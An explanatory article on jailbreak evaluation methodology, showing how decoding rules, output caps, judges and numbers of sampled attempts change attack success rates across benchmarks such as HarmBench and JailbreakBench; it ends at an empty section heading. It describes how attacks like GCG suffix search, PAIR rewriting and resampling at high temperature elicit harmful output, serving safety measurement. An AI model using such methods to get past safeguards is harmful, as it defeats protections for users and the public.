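# How decoding settings and output length limits distort measured jailbreak success rates

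## How a jailbreak test produces its number

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama to refuse requests for dangerous or abusive material. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to provide such material despite this training. People write some jailbreaks by hand, often as role-play or invented scenarios. Programs find others by searching for wording, sometimes strings of near-gibberish, that a particular model fails to refuse. Safety benchmarks usually report a single attack success rate (ASR), which is the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack counts as having obtained a harmful response.

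That percentage depends on the model and the attack, but also on how the software picks each word of the response, where it cuts the response off, how many responses it collects and what rule decides that a response is harmful. Published figures for the same attack on the same model can therefore differ widely. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang et al., 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search that adds a string of characters to a harmful request. Running the search separately for each request gave an ASR of 56% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta. For GCG on the same model, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) measured 31.8% and *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti et al., 2024) measured 3%. The three papers used different requests, judges and output lengths, so no single setting explains the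 gap. *JailbreakBench* attributes its lower GCG figures mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge.

### From request to percentage

A test starts from a list of harmful requests, which the literature calls behaviours. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with GCG, has 500 written as instructions. HarmBench has 510, of which 110 include an image, and JailbreakBench has 100. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 after finding that older lists contained near-duplicates, unanswerable questions and requests that models answer without a jailbreak.

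The attack turns each request into an attack prompt. Chao and colleagues write the task as a search for a prompt P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True, where LLM(P) is the response of the target model (the model under test) and G is the harmful goal. The search itself may use many responses. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, made 88 queries on average against Llama-2 in their runs and still ended with an ASR of 0%. JailbreakBench reports the number of such queries separately from the ASR. In a benchmark, "one response per prompt" describes only the final test of the finished prompt.

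In that final test, the target model receives the attack prompt inside a chat template, often after a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions, and generates a response. The response goes to the judge, which may be a simple rule, a trained classifier or another language model. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) points out that the judge should receive the original request along with the response, because the attack prompt may hide the request's malicious intent.

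Mazeika and colleagues give the formula that turns these labels into a rate. For one behaviour y, attack g and target model f,

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(x_i), y), summed over i = 1 to N.

Here x_1 to x_N are the attack prompts that g produced for the behaviour, f_T(x_i) is the target model's response to x_i when limited to T tokens, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The figure in a results table is the average over behaviours. If the attack supplies one prompt per behaviour, each behaviour contributes 0 or 1, so in a benchmark of 100 behaviours one changed label moves the ASR by one percentage point.

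The output length T is part of the formula, so laboratories that choose different values of T are measuring different quantities. Mazeika and colleagues found that this choice could change ASR by up to 30%. The formula also treats f_T(x_i) as a single fixed text, which is correct only if the model always gives the same response to the same prompt, and that depends on how the software generates text.

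### How a model writes a response

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, so early tokens strongly influence the rest of the response. Zou and colleagues rely on this in GCG, which searches for a suffix that makes an opening such as "Sure, here is" likely. They expect the harmful content to follow.

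The rule for picking the next token is called decoding. For example, a model starting its answer to a harmful request might give probability 0.6 to "I" (the start of "I can't help with that"), 0.3 to "Sure" and 0.1 to "Here".

- **Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token. It picks "I" on every run, however often one repeats the prompt.
- **Sampling** draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about three runs in ten begin with "Sure".
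- **Temperature** adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales them to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the three values become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at τ = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As τ approaches zero the top token takes all the probability, and software treats a temperature of zero as greedy decoding.
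- **Top-k** keeps only the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, "Here" drops out and the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33.
- **Top-p** keeps the most probable tokens that together reach probability p. With p = 0.8 the same two survive, since "I" alone reaches only 0.6. With p = 0.5 only "I" is left, and at this step sampling gives the same result as greedy decoding.

Generation normally ends when the model produces a special end-of-response token. An output cap ends it earlier if the response reaches a maximum number of tokens first, possibly in the middle of a sentence. The cap does not lead the model to write a shorter answer.

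Software has default values for these settings, and they differ from the values benchmarks use. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, for a widely used library that runs open models, lists a default temperature of 1.0 and a default top-k of 50, which apply unless the model's own configuration file sets other values. SGLang's *Sampling parameters*, a manual page for a program that serves models, lists a default output cap of 128 tokens. A paper that doesn't report a setting still used some value for it, and an unreported output cap may be short.

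### Three kinds of judge

The simplest judge labels a response safe if it contains a refusal phrase from a fixed list, such as "I'm sorry", and harmful otherwise. This takes almost no computation, but it treats the absence of a refusal as proof of harm. The documentation of StrongREJECT's *strong_reject.evaluate*, a package of several judges, includes an example where phrase matching gives the maximum score to a response that announces instructions for a bomb but ends without giving any.

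Chao and colleagues tested phrase matching against expert judgement on 200 jailbreak prompts with their responses, plus 100 harmless examples. They took the majority vote of three expert annotators as the correct label. Phrase matching agreed with the experts in 56.0% of cases and labelled 64.2% of the harmless responses harmful, an error called a judge false positive. A later paper, *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), likewise found that judging a response by its opening greatly overestimates ASR compared with using GPT-4o as the judge.

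Other judges read the response and decide whether the model attempted the harmful behaviour. Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 13B to do this. It counts an attack as successful if the tested model exhibited the behaviour or clearly tried to. A request for a keylogger, a program that secretly records typing, can thus succeed even if the code does not run. They chose this criterion to separate the strength of a model's safeguards from its skill. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, they instead check whether the text itself appears. The JailbreakBench judge is somewhat stricter. It is Llama-3-70B, instructed to label a response unsafe only if it contains harmful content and gives specific details, so a bare "Sure" does not count. It agreed with the experts in 90.7% of cases and wrongly labelled 11.6% of harmless responses unsafe.

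A yes-or-no label cannot distinguish a complete answer from a feeble one, and Souly and colleagues replaced it with a score. A language model first notes whether the response refuses, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A response that does not refuse and earns a 4 for specificity and a 3 for being convincing gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal gets 0, and so does a response that is neither specific nor convincing. The average of these scores is not an ASR, because an average of 0.3 could come from full answers to 30% of the requests or from weak answers to all of them. To get a success rate, one has to choose a threshold above which a score counts as a success.

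To test the StrongREJECT score, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses from 0 to 1 for how much they would help someone with the harmful goal. Phrase matching exceeded the human ratings by 0.484 on average, while the StrongREJECT score exceeded them by 0.012 and the HarmBench classifier by 0.013. The HarmBench classifier did much worse in the comparison by Chao and colleagues, where it labelled 26.8% of harmless responses harmful. The two results are compatible because many of those false positives came from the 100 harmless examples that Chao and colleagues had picked for their resemblance to harmful ones, whereas Souly and colleagues tested judges only on responses to forbidden requests. A judge's error rate can therefore change when an experiment changes the mix of responses.

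Judges can have length limits too. In the StrongREJECT package, both the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's own small trained judge have a default maximum response length of 512. A long response may lose its ending before the judge scores it, even if the target model generated it in full.

### The settings that benchmarks use

The table lists the decoding settings of four widely used benchmarks and of FrankensteinBench, which Shukla and colleagues released in 2026 with 11,279 harmful requests. "Implied" marks a value that follows from the procedure but that the paper does not state.

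| Benchmark | Temperature | Output cap (tokens) | Responses per attack prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench with GCG, Zou and colleagues | 0 for GPT and Claude models; 0.9 with top-p 0.95 for PaLM-2; not stated for open models | Not stated | One (implied); eight for PaLM-2, with any success counted |
| HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues | Greedy | 512 | One |
| JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues | 0 | 150 by default | One |
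| StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues | Not stated for the main experiments | Not stated | One (implied) |
| FrankensteinBench, Shukla and colleagues | Greedy | 2,048 | One (implied) |

The caps on output length differ by a factor of almost fourteen between JailbreakBench and FrankensteinBench, but nearly all the benchmarks that state their settings use greedy decoding and a single response per prompt. The main exception is the PaLM-2 test in the oldest benchmark, by Zou and colleagues. They noticed that PaLM-2, a Google model, was more likely to produce harmful completions under its default sampling settings than under deterministic ones. They kept the defaults, checked eight responses per prompt and counted the attack as successful if any of the eight was harmful. The 66% they report for PaLM-2 is therefore not directly comparable with the 46.9% they report for GPT-4 at temperature 0, although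 both appear in the same row of their results.

StrongREJECT lets whoever runs it choose the temperature and output length cap. The documentation for *strong_reject.generate*, the function that queries target models, lists no default for either, and the function accepts extra settings from the user. Inspect Evals' *StrongREJECT*, a version for the UK government's evaluation software, has a command-line option for temperature. Two StrongREJECT results are comparable only if both come with their settings.

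### Why greedy decoding became the default

One reason to use greedy decoding is efficiency. A second response to the same prompt should be identical to the first, so there is no need to generate it. Mazeika and colleagues assume greedy decoding "to improve evaluation efficiency" and cite earlier work, including the GCG paper, that did the same. Shukla and colleagues tested 15 models with 70 jailbreaks on 11,279 requests, which comes to about 11.8 million combinations, close to the roughly 12 million responses they report judging. Sampling ten responses for each combination would have required about 118 million responses and as many calls to the judge.

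The other reason is reproducibility. Chao and colleagues chose temperature 0 and the 150-token default, and published their attack prompts, so that others could repeat their results. When the response is fixed, anyone with the same model and prompt can check a claimed success. Shukla and colleagues also use fixed responses because their attack learns by trial and error which jailbreak works best on a model, and their analysis assumes that the outcome of every jailbreak on every request is fixed in advance. These are good reasons to run a test this way, but they don't make the single response typical of what users get from a deployed model that samples.

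Setting the temperature to 0 does not make results fully reproducible. Chao and colleagues found that running some models through a cloud provider instead of locally shifted ASR by 1 to 3 percentage points, even at temperature 0. Souly and colleagues sent one prompt to GPT-4 three times at temperature 0 and got three different texts, all of them useless to an attacker. Commercial models also change over time, which no decoding setting can prevent. After Chao and colleagues released their attack prompts, the success rate of the GCG prompts on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches.

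## What "real harmfulness" could mean: four different rates

Whether a greedy test understates or overstates harm depends on the quantity it is compared with. Researchers use several, and most of them start from p, the probability that a single sampled response to a given prompt is harmful. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) uses a similar quantity, the probability that the next sampled response leaks information the model should have forgotten. A model has too many possible responses for anyone to calculate p exactly, so testers estimate it by sampling. If 4 of 20 sampled responses to a prompt are harmful, the estimate is 0.2.

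A prompt has a value of p only for a particular model with particular sampling settings. If those settings stay fixed and the judge makes no mistakes, there are four common ways to get a success rate for a whole benchmark:

- The **greedy rate** is the share of prompts whose greedy response is harmful.
- The **per-response rate** is the average of p over all prompts.
- The **any-of-k rate** is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k. For one prompt, (1 − p)^k is the probability that k independent attempts all turn out harmless, so the formula gives the probability of at least one harmful response.
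- The **all-of-k rate** is the average of p^k, the probability that all k attempts are harmful.

The four rates differ when the model samples its output. Under perfectly deterministic decoding, every p would be 0 or 1 and the rates would be equal, so a benchmark that uses greedy decoding can report "the ASR" without specifying which rate.

A tester who has already sampled n responses to a prompt doesn't need new batches of k attempts to estimate the any-of-k and all-of-k rates. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for AI agents in tasks such as customer service, gives formulas based on the number c of successes among the n responses:

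any-of-k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all-of-k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If 2 of 5 responses are harmful, then of the 10 possible pairs of responses, three contain no harmful response and one contains two, so the estimates are 0.7 for any-of-2 and 0.1 for all-of-2. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds that these formulas assume exchangeable attempts, which requires that earlier attempts not change the conditions for later ones. The assumption fails if an attacker rewrites the prompt after each refusal, or if a provider suspends the account after the third try.

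### Which question each rate answers

The per-response rate describes ordinary use. It is the share of answers that would be harmful if people sent each benchmark prompt once to a deployed model that samples. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines ASR this way, as the proportion of responses under attack that violate its rules, and compares it with the rate for the same requests without an attack. The per-response rate is not the share of harmful answers in a product's whole traffic, since few users send jailbreaks.

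A persistent attacker can retry after a refusal and needs only one success. The any-of-k rate fits this case, provided that the attacker can recognise a useful answer and nobody stops the attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes it as a common form of ASR and stresses that it is a fraction of goals, not of responses. *Leak@k* (2025) makes a related criticism of an earlier test of whether models have forgotten information, which averages leakage over several sampled responses even though an adversary can keep sampling until something leaks.

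The all-of-k rate measures reliability. It matters to someone who wants to build a jailbreak into a program, or pass it on to others, without checking every output. As k grows, the rate approaches the share of prompts with p = 1. τ-bench introduced the measure to test whether an agent completes the same task every time. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) applies the idea to jailbreaks and counts a prompt as successful only if k evaluations in a row return a harmful label. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to 0, so it came from inconsistent labels and is weak evidence of how reliably the prompts work on the target model.

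The greedy rate directly describes only deployments that use greedy decoding. For any other deployment, it is a proxy for one of the other three rates.

The choice of rate can matter a lot in tests of ordinary abilities, where success means completing a task correctly. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each succeeded in 29% of single attempts, but GLM-5.2 succeeded on all eight attempts for 16% of tasks, while Kimi K3 did so for almost none. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 93.9% of tasks, the highest rate of any model tested, but succeeded all 20 times on only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest rate of succeeding all 20 times, at 47.5%.

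### How often and how bad

All four rates count harmful responses, but none measures how much damage a response could do. A prompt with p = 0.9 may yield only what a library book contains, while one with p = 0.001 may yield something dangerous. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) grades severity separately, and only for responses that a judge has already counted as successes. Its lowest grade includes "successes" that merely restate the task.

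Disputes over real jailbreaks often depend on this distinction. After a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Even if Anthropic was right, a lenient judge could have counted the outputs that did come from the model as successes.

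Severity can also vary with p. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models on 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, and sampled 20 responses to each. Outcomes were most consistent for requests about self-harm and by far the least consistent for requests about copyrighted material. Repeated attempts on such a list would add many copyright successes to the any-of-k rate, and a reader who sees only the total could mistake them for more serious harms.

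### An example with 100 prompts

Suppose two models face the same 100 attack prompts. Model A has p = 0.9 on 10 prompts, p = 0.2 on 30 and p = 0.001 on the other 60. Model B has p = 0.6 on 40 prompts and p = 0 on the other 60. Suppose also that greedy decoding gives a harmful response exactly when p exceeds 0.5.

| Rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10% | 40% |
| Per-response | 15.1% | 24% |
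| Any-of-10 | 37.4% | 40.0% |
| All-of-10 | 3.5% | 0.2% |

For Model A, only the first 10 prompts have p above one half, so the greedy rate is 10%. Sampling one response to each prompt would produce 10 × 0.9 + 30 × 0.2 + 60 × 0.001 = 15.06 harmful responses on average. With ten attempts per prompt, each prompt in the first group almost always succeeds at least once. Each prompt in the second group does so with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.893, which adds 26.8 successes on average. The third group adds 0.6, for a total of about 37.4 prompts out of 100. The probability that all ten attempts succeed is 0.9^10, or about 0.349, for each prompt in the first group and negligible for the others, so this happens for about 3.5 prompts out of 100.

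The any-of-k formula has to be applied to each prompt's own p before averaging, because extra attempts barely change the result for prompts that almost always or almost never succeed. For Model A, putting the average p into the formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.1506)^10, or about 80%, more than twice the correct 37.4%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) likewise treats the rate as an average over prompts with different probabilities.

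The greedy test understates Model A's per-response rate by about 5 points and overstates Model B's by 16, because it makes two opposite errors. When the greedy response is harmful, the test counts a full success, although a sampled response would be harmless with probability 1 − p. When the greedy response is harmless, the test counts nothing and misses the probability p that a sampled response would be harmful. For Model A, the first error adds 10 × 0.1 = 1 point and the second subtracts 6.06. For Model B, the first adds 40 × 0.4 = 16 points and the second subtracts none. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) states that greedy evaluation overestimates a model's robustness. That describes cases like Model A, but greedy evaluation can also underestimate robustness, as it does for Model B.

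It is easier to predict whether the greedy rate will be above or below the other two rates, any-of-10 and all-of-10. If greedy decoding follows the one-half rule, every prompt it counts as harmful has p above 0.5 and will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts. The greedy rate therefore can't noticeably exceed the any-of-10 rate, though it can be far lower. The other prompts have p of 0.5 or less, and each succeeds ten times in a row with probability below 0.001, so the all-of-10 rate can't noticeably exceed the greedy rate.

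In real models, some prompts have intermediate values of p. Larsen labelled each response from Llama 3.1 8B a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For 68% of the requests, all 20 responses received the same label. For 14.3%, fewer than 16 of the 20 shared a label. These figures don't show how p is distributed under a jailbreak, because Larsen pooled four temperatures and used plain requests.

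### Why the one-half rule is only approximate

The rule would always hold if the outcome depended on a single choice between two tokens, one leading to a refusal and the other to harmful content, because greedy decoding would pick the more likely one. With three tokens, the rule can fail. Suppose a response begins with "I" with probability 0.4, "Sure" with probability 0.35 and "Here" with probability 0.25, and that "I" always leads to a refusal while the other two always lead to harmful content. Then p is 0.6, but greedy decoding picks "I" and the model refuses. If instead "I" led to harmful content and the other two to refusals, p would be 0.4 and the greedy response would be harmful.

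The mismatch arises because greedy decoding compares single tokens, while p adds up the probabilities of all harmful responses, however they begin. Greedy decoding maximises the probability of the next token, not of the whole text (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). The resulting text also accounts for very little of the probability across everything the model could write. If the top token has probability 0.45 at every step, a sequence of seven top tokens has a probability of about 0.0037. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, found that even the most probable machine translation outputs hold so little probability that the top one is "essentially arbitrary".

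Refusals are an easier case than translations because differently worded refusals all count as harmless. If nearly every likely opening leads to a refusal, the greedy path very probably does too. The rule should therefore work well when p is near 0 or 1 and poorly in between.

On reasoning problems, the greedy answer can often differ from the most common sampled answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) compared the two. On one set of problems, the greedy answer was right 56.5% of the time and the most common sampled answer 74.4%, so for at least 17.9% of the problems, only the most common sampled answer was right. The gap may be a different size for refusals, which often depend on the first few words.

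### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when a difference between two ASRs supports a conclusion about which model is safer or which attack is stronger. Their argument has four premises:

1. Such a conclusion goes beyond the responses that the researchers collected. If one attack scores 65% and another 40%, the first did better in that experiment. To call it the better attack is to generalise to untested cases and to assume that the rate captures what "better" means.
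2. An ASR is therefore an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, one has to specify what counts as harmful, which requests matter, the conditions of the attack and how to combine several attempts at the same request.
3. The two underlying probabilities must be meaningful to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues call this conceptual coherence. A medical trial would lack it if it compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.
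4. Each ASR must accurately measure its own underlying probability, which they call measurement validity. The requests must really be ones a model should refuse, and the judge must apply the intended definition of harm.

They conclude that conceptual coherence and measurement validity together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison, and that published comparisons often lack one or both.

The any-of-k formula supports the third premise because, whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, extra attempts raise the rate even though neither the model nor the attack has changed. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported an ASR of 89% for their attack, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation varies the decoding settings without changing the request. Huang and colleagues sampled eight responses under each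 of 49 settings, 392 in all, and used a scoring model to pick the one to judge. For GCG they judged a single response to the final prompt. With p = 0.01, at least one of 392 attempts succeeds with probability 0.98, so the gap between 89% and 31% doesn't show that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using prompts from different stages of its 500-step search.

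They then tested how much the decoding settings contributed. Using Huang and colleagues' 100 requests, they drew 49 responses per request under each of the 49 settings. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the per-response rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature, top-k and top-p. At higher temperatures p fell for many requests, but more requests moved from practically zero to a small positive value. The average hardly changed, but the any-of-49 rate rose because a request with a small p can still succeed at least once in 49 attempts. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, the per-response rate also rose more clearly, so the flat average does not hold for every model.

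Chouldechova and colleagues also tested Llama 2 7B Chat on 160 requests from Chu and colleagues (2024), who had compared 17 jailbreaks using about 50 attempts each. They sent each request 50 times at temperature 2.0 without any jailbreak, and got an any-of-50 rate of 83%. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak reached 88% and most of the others less than 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the ranking is only suggestive. Still, a new attack should beat simple resampling before anyone credits its success to its wording.

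Support for the fourth premise comes partly from the same list of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would be clearly acceptable. Their own 83% figure has the same weakness, so it can help compare attacks on these requests but is a poor measure of how dangerous the model is. Judges also introduce error. In a calculated example, a judge that is 80% accurate on each of two equally harmful models gives them average ASRs of 60% and 46%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each.

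For Model A, one laboratory could report 10% from a greedy test and another 37.4% from ten sampled attempts, using the same prompts and the same perfect judge. Both numbers would be valid measurements of different things, and the gap between them would not reflect a difference in safety. Zou and colleagues' figures for PaLM-2 and GPT-4 have the same problem. The number of attack variants can also matter. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points between the ASR of an attack's best variant and the share of prompts on which at least one variant succeeded.

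Some comparisons don't need matching rates. For the same attack on the same model, the any-of-k rate is never below the per-response rate, which is never below the all-of-k rate. So if one attack's per-response rate is higher than another's any-of-10 rate, the first attack is ahead on both measures. Huang and colleagues' result doesn't allow this inference, because the higher number came from the more lenient rule. Giving each attack the same number of attempts doesn't automatically make a comparison fair. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* notes that attacks can also differ in the compute they use for auxiliary models, gradient calculations and longer responses. Someone who cares about an attacker's resources might reasonably compare success at equal compute, even if one attack then gets many more attempts.

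Comparing two models on the same kind of rate may not settle which is safer, because the answer can depend on the rate chosen. Model B looks four times as harmful as Model A in a greedy test, but only 1.6 times as harmful per response. With ten attempts per prompt, they are almost level, at 40.0% for Model B and 37.4% for Model A. With 100 attempts, Model A looks more harmful, at 45.7% against 40.0%, because some of its 60 prompts with p = 0.001 succeed, while Model B's 60 prompts with p = 0 never do.

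## Whether one greedy response represents the model

Several papers, including those by Beyer and colleagues and Scholten and colleagues, argue that greedy tests make models look safer than they are. Deployed models sample their responses, and a harmful response can be fairly likely without being the one that greedy decoding produces. A test that collects only the greedy response misses the harmful one and records the request as safely handled.

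These steps alone don't show that greedy tests overstate safety, because greedy tests can also understate it, as they did when Model B looked worse than its per-response rate justified. The overall effect depends on which error is larger and on how many attempts the comparison allows.

### Do deployed models sample?

Many deployed models sample their responses, but not all do. Larsen lists a default temperature of 1.0 for the Claude 3.5 Haiku API, and PaLM-2 also sampled by default when Zou and colleagues tested it. But developers can set the temperature to 0, for example to get consistent output from an automated process, and anyone running an open model can choose any setting.

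### Harmful responses that greedy decoding hides

There is good evidence that greedy decoding can hide unwanted responses. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Its greedy answers to questions about the books suggested that the training had worked. Scholten and colleagues then sampled 1,024 answers to each question and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. From the number of leaks, they calculated an upper bound on the probability that the next answer would leak. The bound is the probability at which that many leaks or fewer would occur only 1% of the time. It was above 10% for 38% of the questions, which means that about 80 or more of the 1,024 answers to each of those questions were leaks.

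Their evidence on harmful requests is weaker. They sent the 100 JailbreakBench requests, without jailbreaks, to Phi-1.5, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, and sampled 1,024 responses of 128 tokens to each request. They report that responses were more toxic on average under sampling than under greedy decoding, but the averages they show come from a single request per model. For the full set of requests, they give upper bounds on p. These bounds are above zero even when all 1,024 sampled responses are harmless, in which case the bound is 0.45%. A greedy result of zero will therefore always look too low by comparison, even for a request that the model never answers.

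*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compares one greedy response with 10,000 responses sampled at temperature 1.0 for each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests, again without jailbreaks. All but one of the models gave harmful greedy responses to at most five requests (fewer than 1.6%). Sampling raised the number of requests with at least one harmful response by a factor of 6 to 60, depending on the model. The experiment shows that many requests have a low but nonzero p. It doesn't show whether a typical sampled response is more harmful than the greedy one, because it changed both the decoding rule and the number of responses.

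### Replacing the greedy response with one sampled response

Isolating the effect of the decoding rule requires comparing the greedy response with a single sampled response, or with the average over many. Beyer and colleagues report in an appendix that 16.43% of greedy responses and 14.07% of individual sampled responses were harmful across all their experiments. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.063), and it runs against the argument, since greedy responses were harmful more often.

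The difference and its p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 4.8 percentage points for the greedy rate minus the sampled rate. On average in these experiments, greedy decoding therefore understated the per-response rate by very little, if at all, and may have overstated it by several points. Because the average covers several models and attacks, larger gaps in opposite directions could still cancel out.

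Other comparisons show small gaps, in both directions. *PoisonForge* (2026) tests models that an attacker has corrupted during training, so its success rates are not jailbreak rates. It compares greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.7 across 48 combinations of model and attack configuration. The two rates differed by 1.8 points on average within a configuration, and the ranking of configurations barely changed. In an unlearning test with invented authors, Scholten and colleagues found that average leakage under sampling matched greedy leakage for two of the methods they tried.

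Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, tested four models on four benchmarks of ordinary abilities and compared the greedy score with the average score of 50 responses per prompt sampled at temperature 0.7. Greedy decoding scored higher in 11 of the 16 model-benchmark pairs, lower in four and the same in one. All four lower scores came from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, so the direction of the gap seems to depend on the task.

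| Test | Greedy | Sampled, per response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, all experiments (Beyer and colleagues) | 16.4% | 14.1% |
| Harmful responses to plain requests, Llama 3.1 8B (Beyer and colleagues) | 16% | 12% |
| Harmful responses to plain requests, Gemma 3 1B (Beyer and colleagues) | 8% | 7% |
| Attack success on corrupted models (*PoisonForge*) | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| IFEval, instruction following, Llama 3.1 8B (Zhang and colleagues) | 74.5% | 71.1% |
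| MuSR, reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B (Zhang and colleagues) | 24.8% | 29.0% |

Even where the gap is small, the two methods have different kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues treat a benchmark as n prompts, each with its own p, and suppose that these values have mean μ and variance σ² in the population from which the prompts come. If the tester samples k responses per prompt and averages all the results, the variance of that average is

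(μ − μ² − σ²) / (nk) + σ² / n.

The first term comes from the randomness of the responses and shrinks as k grows. The second comes from the choice of prompts, and extra responses don't reduce it. The average is unbiased even with k = 1, meaning that its expected value is the true per-response rate.

Model A has a per-response rate of 15.1% on its 100 prompts. The average of p(1 − p) across those prompts, which equals μ − μ² − σ², is 0.0576. If these prompts are the only ones of interest, sampling one response to each gives a standard error of √(0.0576 / 100), or 2.4 percentage points. Sampling ten responses to each reduces it to 0.8 points. The greedy test has no random error of this kind, but it gives 10% every time, so repeating it never closes the 5-point gap. Sampling one response per prompt takes the same amount of compute as the greedy test and would usually give an estimate closer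 to 15.1%.

If the 100 prompts represent a wider population, the second term also matters. The standard error is then 3.6 points with one response per prompt and 2.8 with ten. Going beyond ten would barely lower it, so adding prompts then helps more.

If each question gets only one sampled response, the score changes from run to run. On MuSR, which has 756 questions, Zhang and colleagues found gaps of 5.4 to 8.6 points between a model's best and worst single-response runs. A laboratory that publishes one such run could mistake luck for an improvement.

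### Going from one response to many

Collecting more responses has a much larger effect than changing the decoding rule. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) reports both the per-response rate and the any-of-k rate from one experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and the 313 StrongREJECT requests. Its judge counted both harmful responses and non-refusals as failures. After five sampled responses per request, 5.9% of responses were failures, and 36 requests had at least one. After 25 responses per request, the share of failures was almost the same, at 6.2%, but 57 requests had at least one, including 21 that had produced none in the first five responses.

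Those figures come from tests without a safety prompt. With a basic one, only 46 of 7,825 responses were failures, and all 46 came from six requests. Failures can be rare across a benchmark but common for a few of its requests.

Beyer and colleagues combined repeated sampling with five automated jailbreak attacks (GCG, its variant REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and BEAST) on the first 100 HarmBench requests. The targets were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, and versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 7B with added defences. They kept every intermediate prompt from each search and sampled many responses to each at temperature 0.7. A response counted as a success if the StrongREJECT judge scored it above 0.5. They compared the results with the standard procedure of generating one greedy response to the finished prompt.

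With the same amount of computation, sampling raised ASR by up to 37 percentage points. This gain is possible because one GCG search step takes about as much computation as sampling 90 responses of 256 tokens. The attack ran for up to 250 steps, and skipping a few of them frees enough computation to sample hundreds of responses.

The 37-point gain combines random decoding, more responses and a shorter search. Random decoding probably contributed little, because greedy responses were harmful at least as often as individual sampled ones in the one-response comparison. The shorter search should not have raised the success rate either, though it may have lowered it only slightly, since Beyer and colleagues found that only GCG and, less clearly, PAIR kept producing better prompts as the search went on. Most of the gain must then come from repeated attempts. It is evidence that greedy tests understate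 what a persistent attacker can obtain, but it provides little information about someone who sends each prompt once.

Extra attempts can also change which of two real models looks safer, as they did with the invented figures for Model A and Model B. Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B had a lower ASR than Llama 3.1 8B with one response (25% against 32%) but a higher one with 50 sampled responses (73% against 65%). Beyer and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's greater tendency to produce rare but severe responses. *Estimating Tail Risks* found a similar reversal without jailbreaks, between a Llama model and Qwen2.5-7B, but only after 1,000 responses per request.

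### Refusals that depend on the seed

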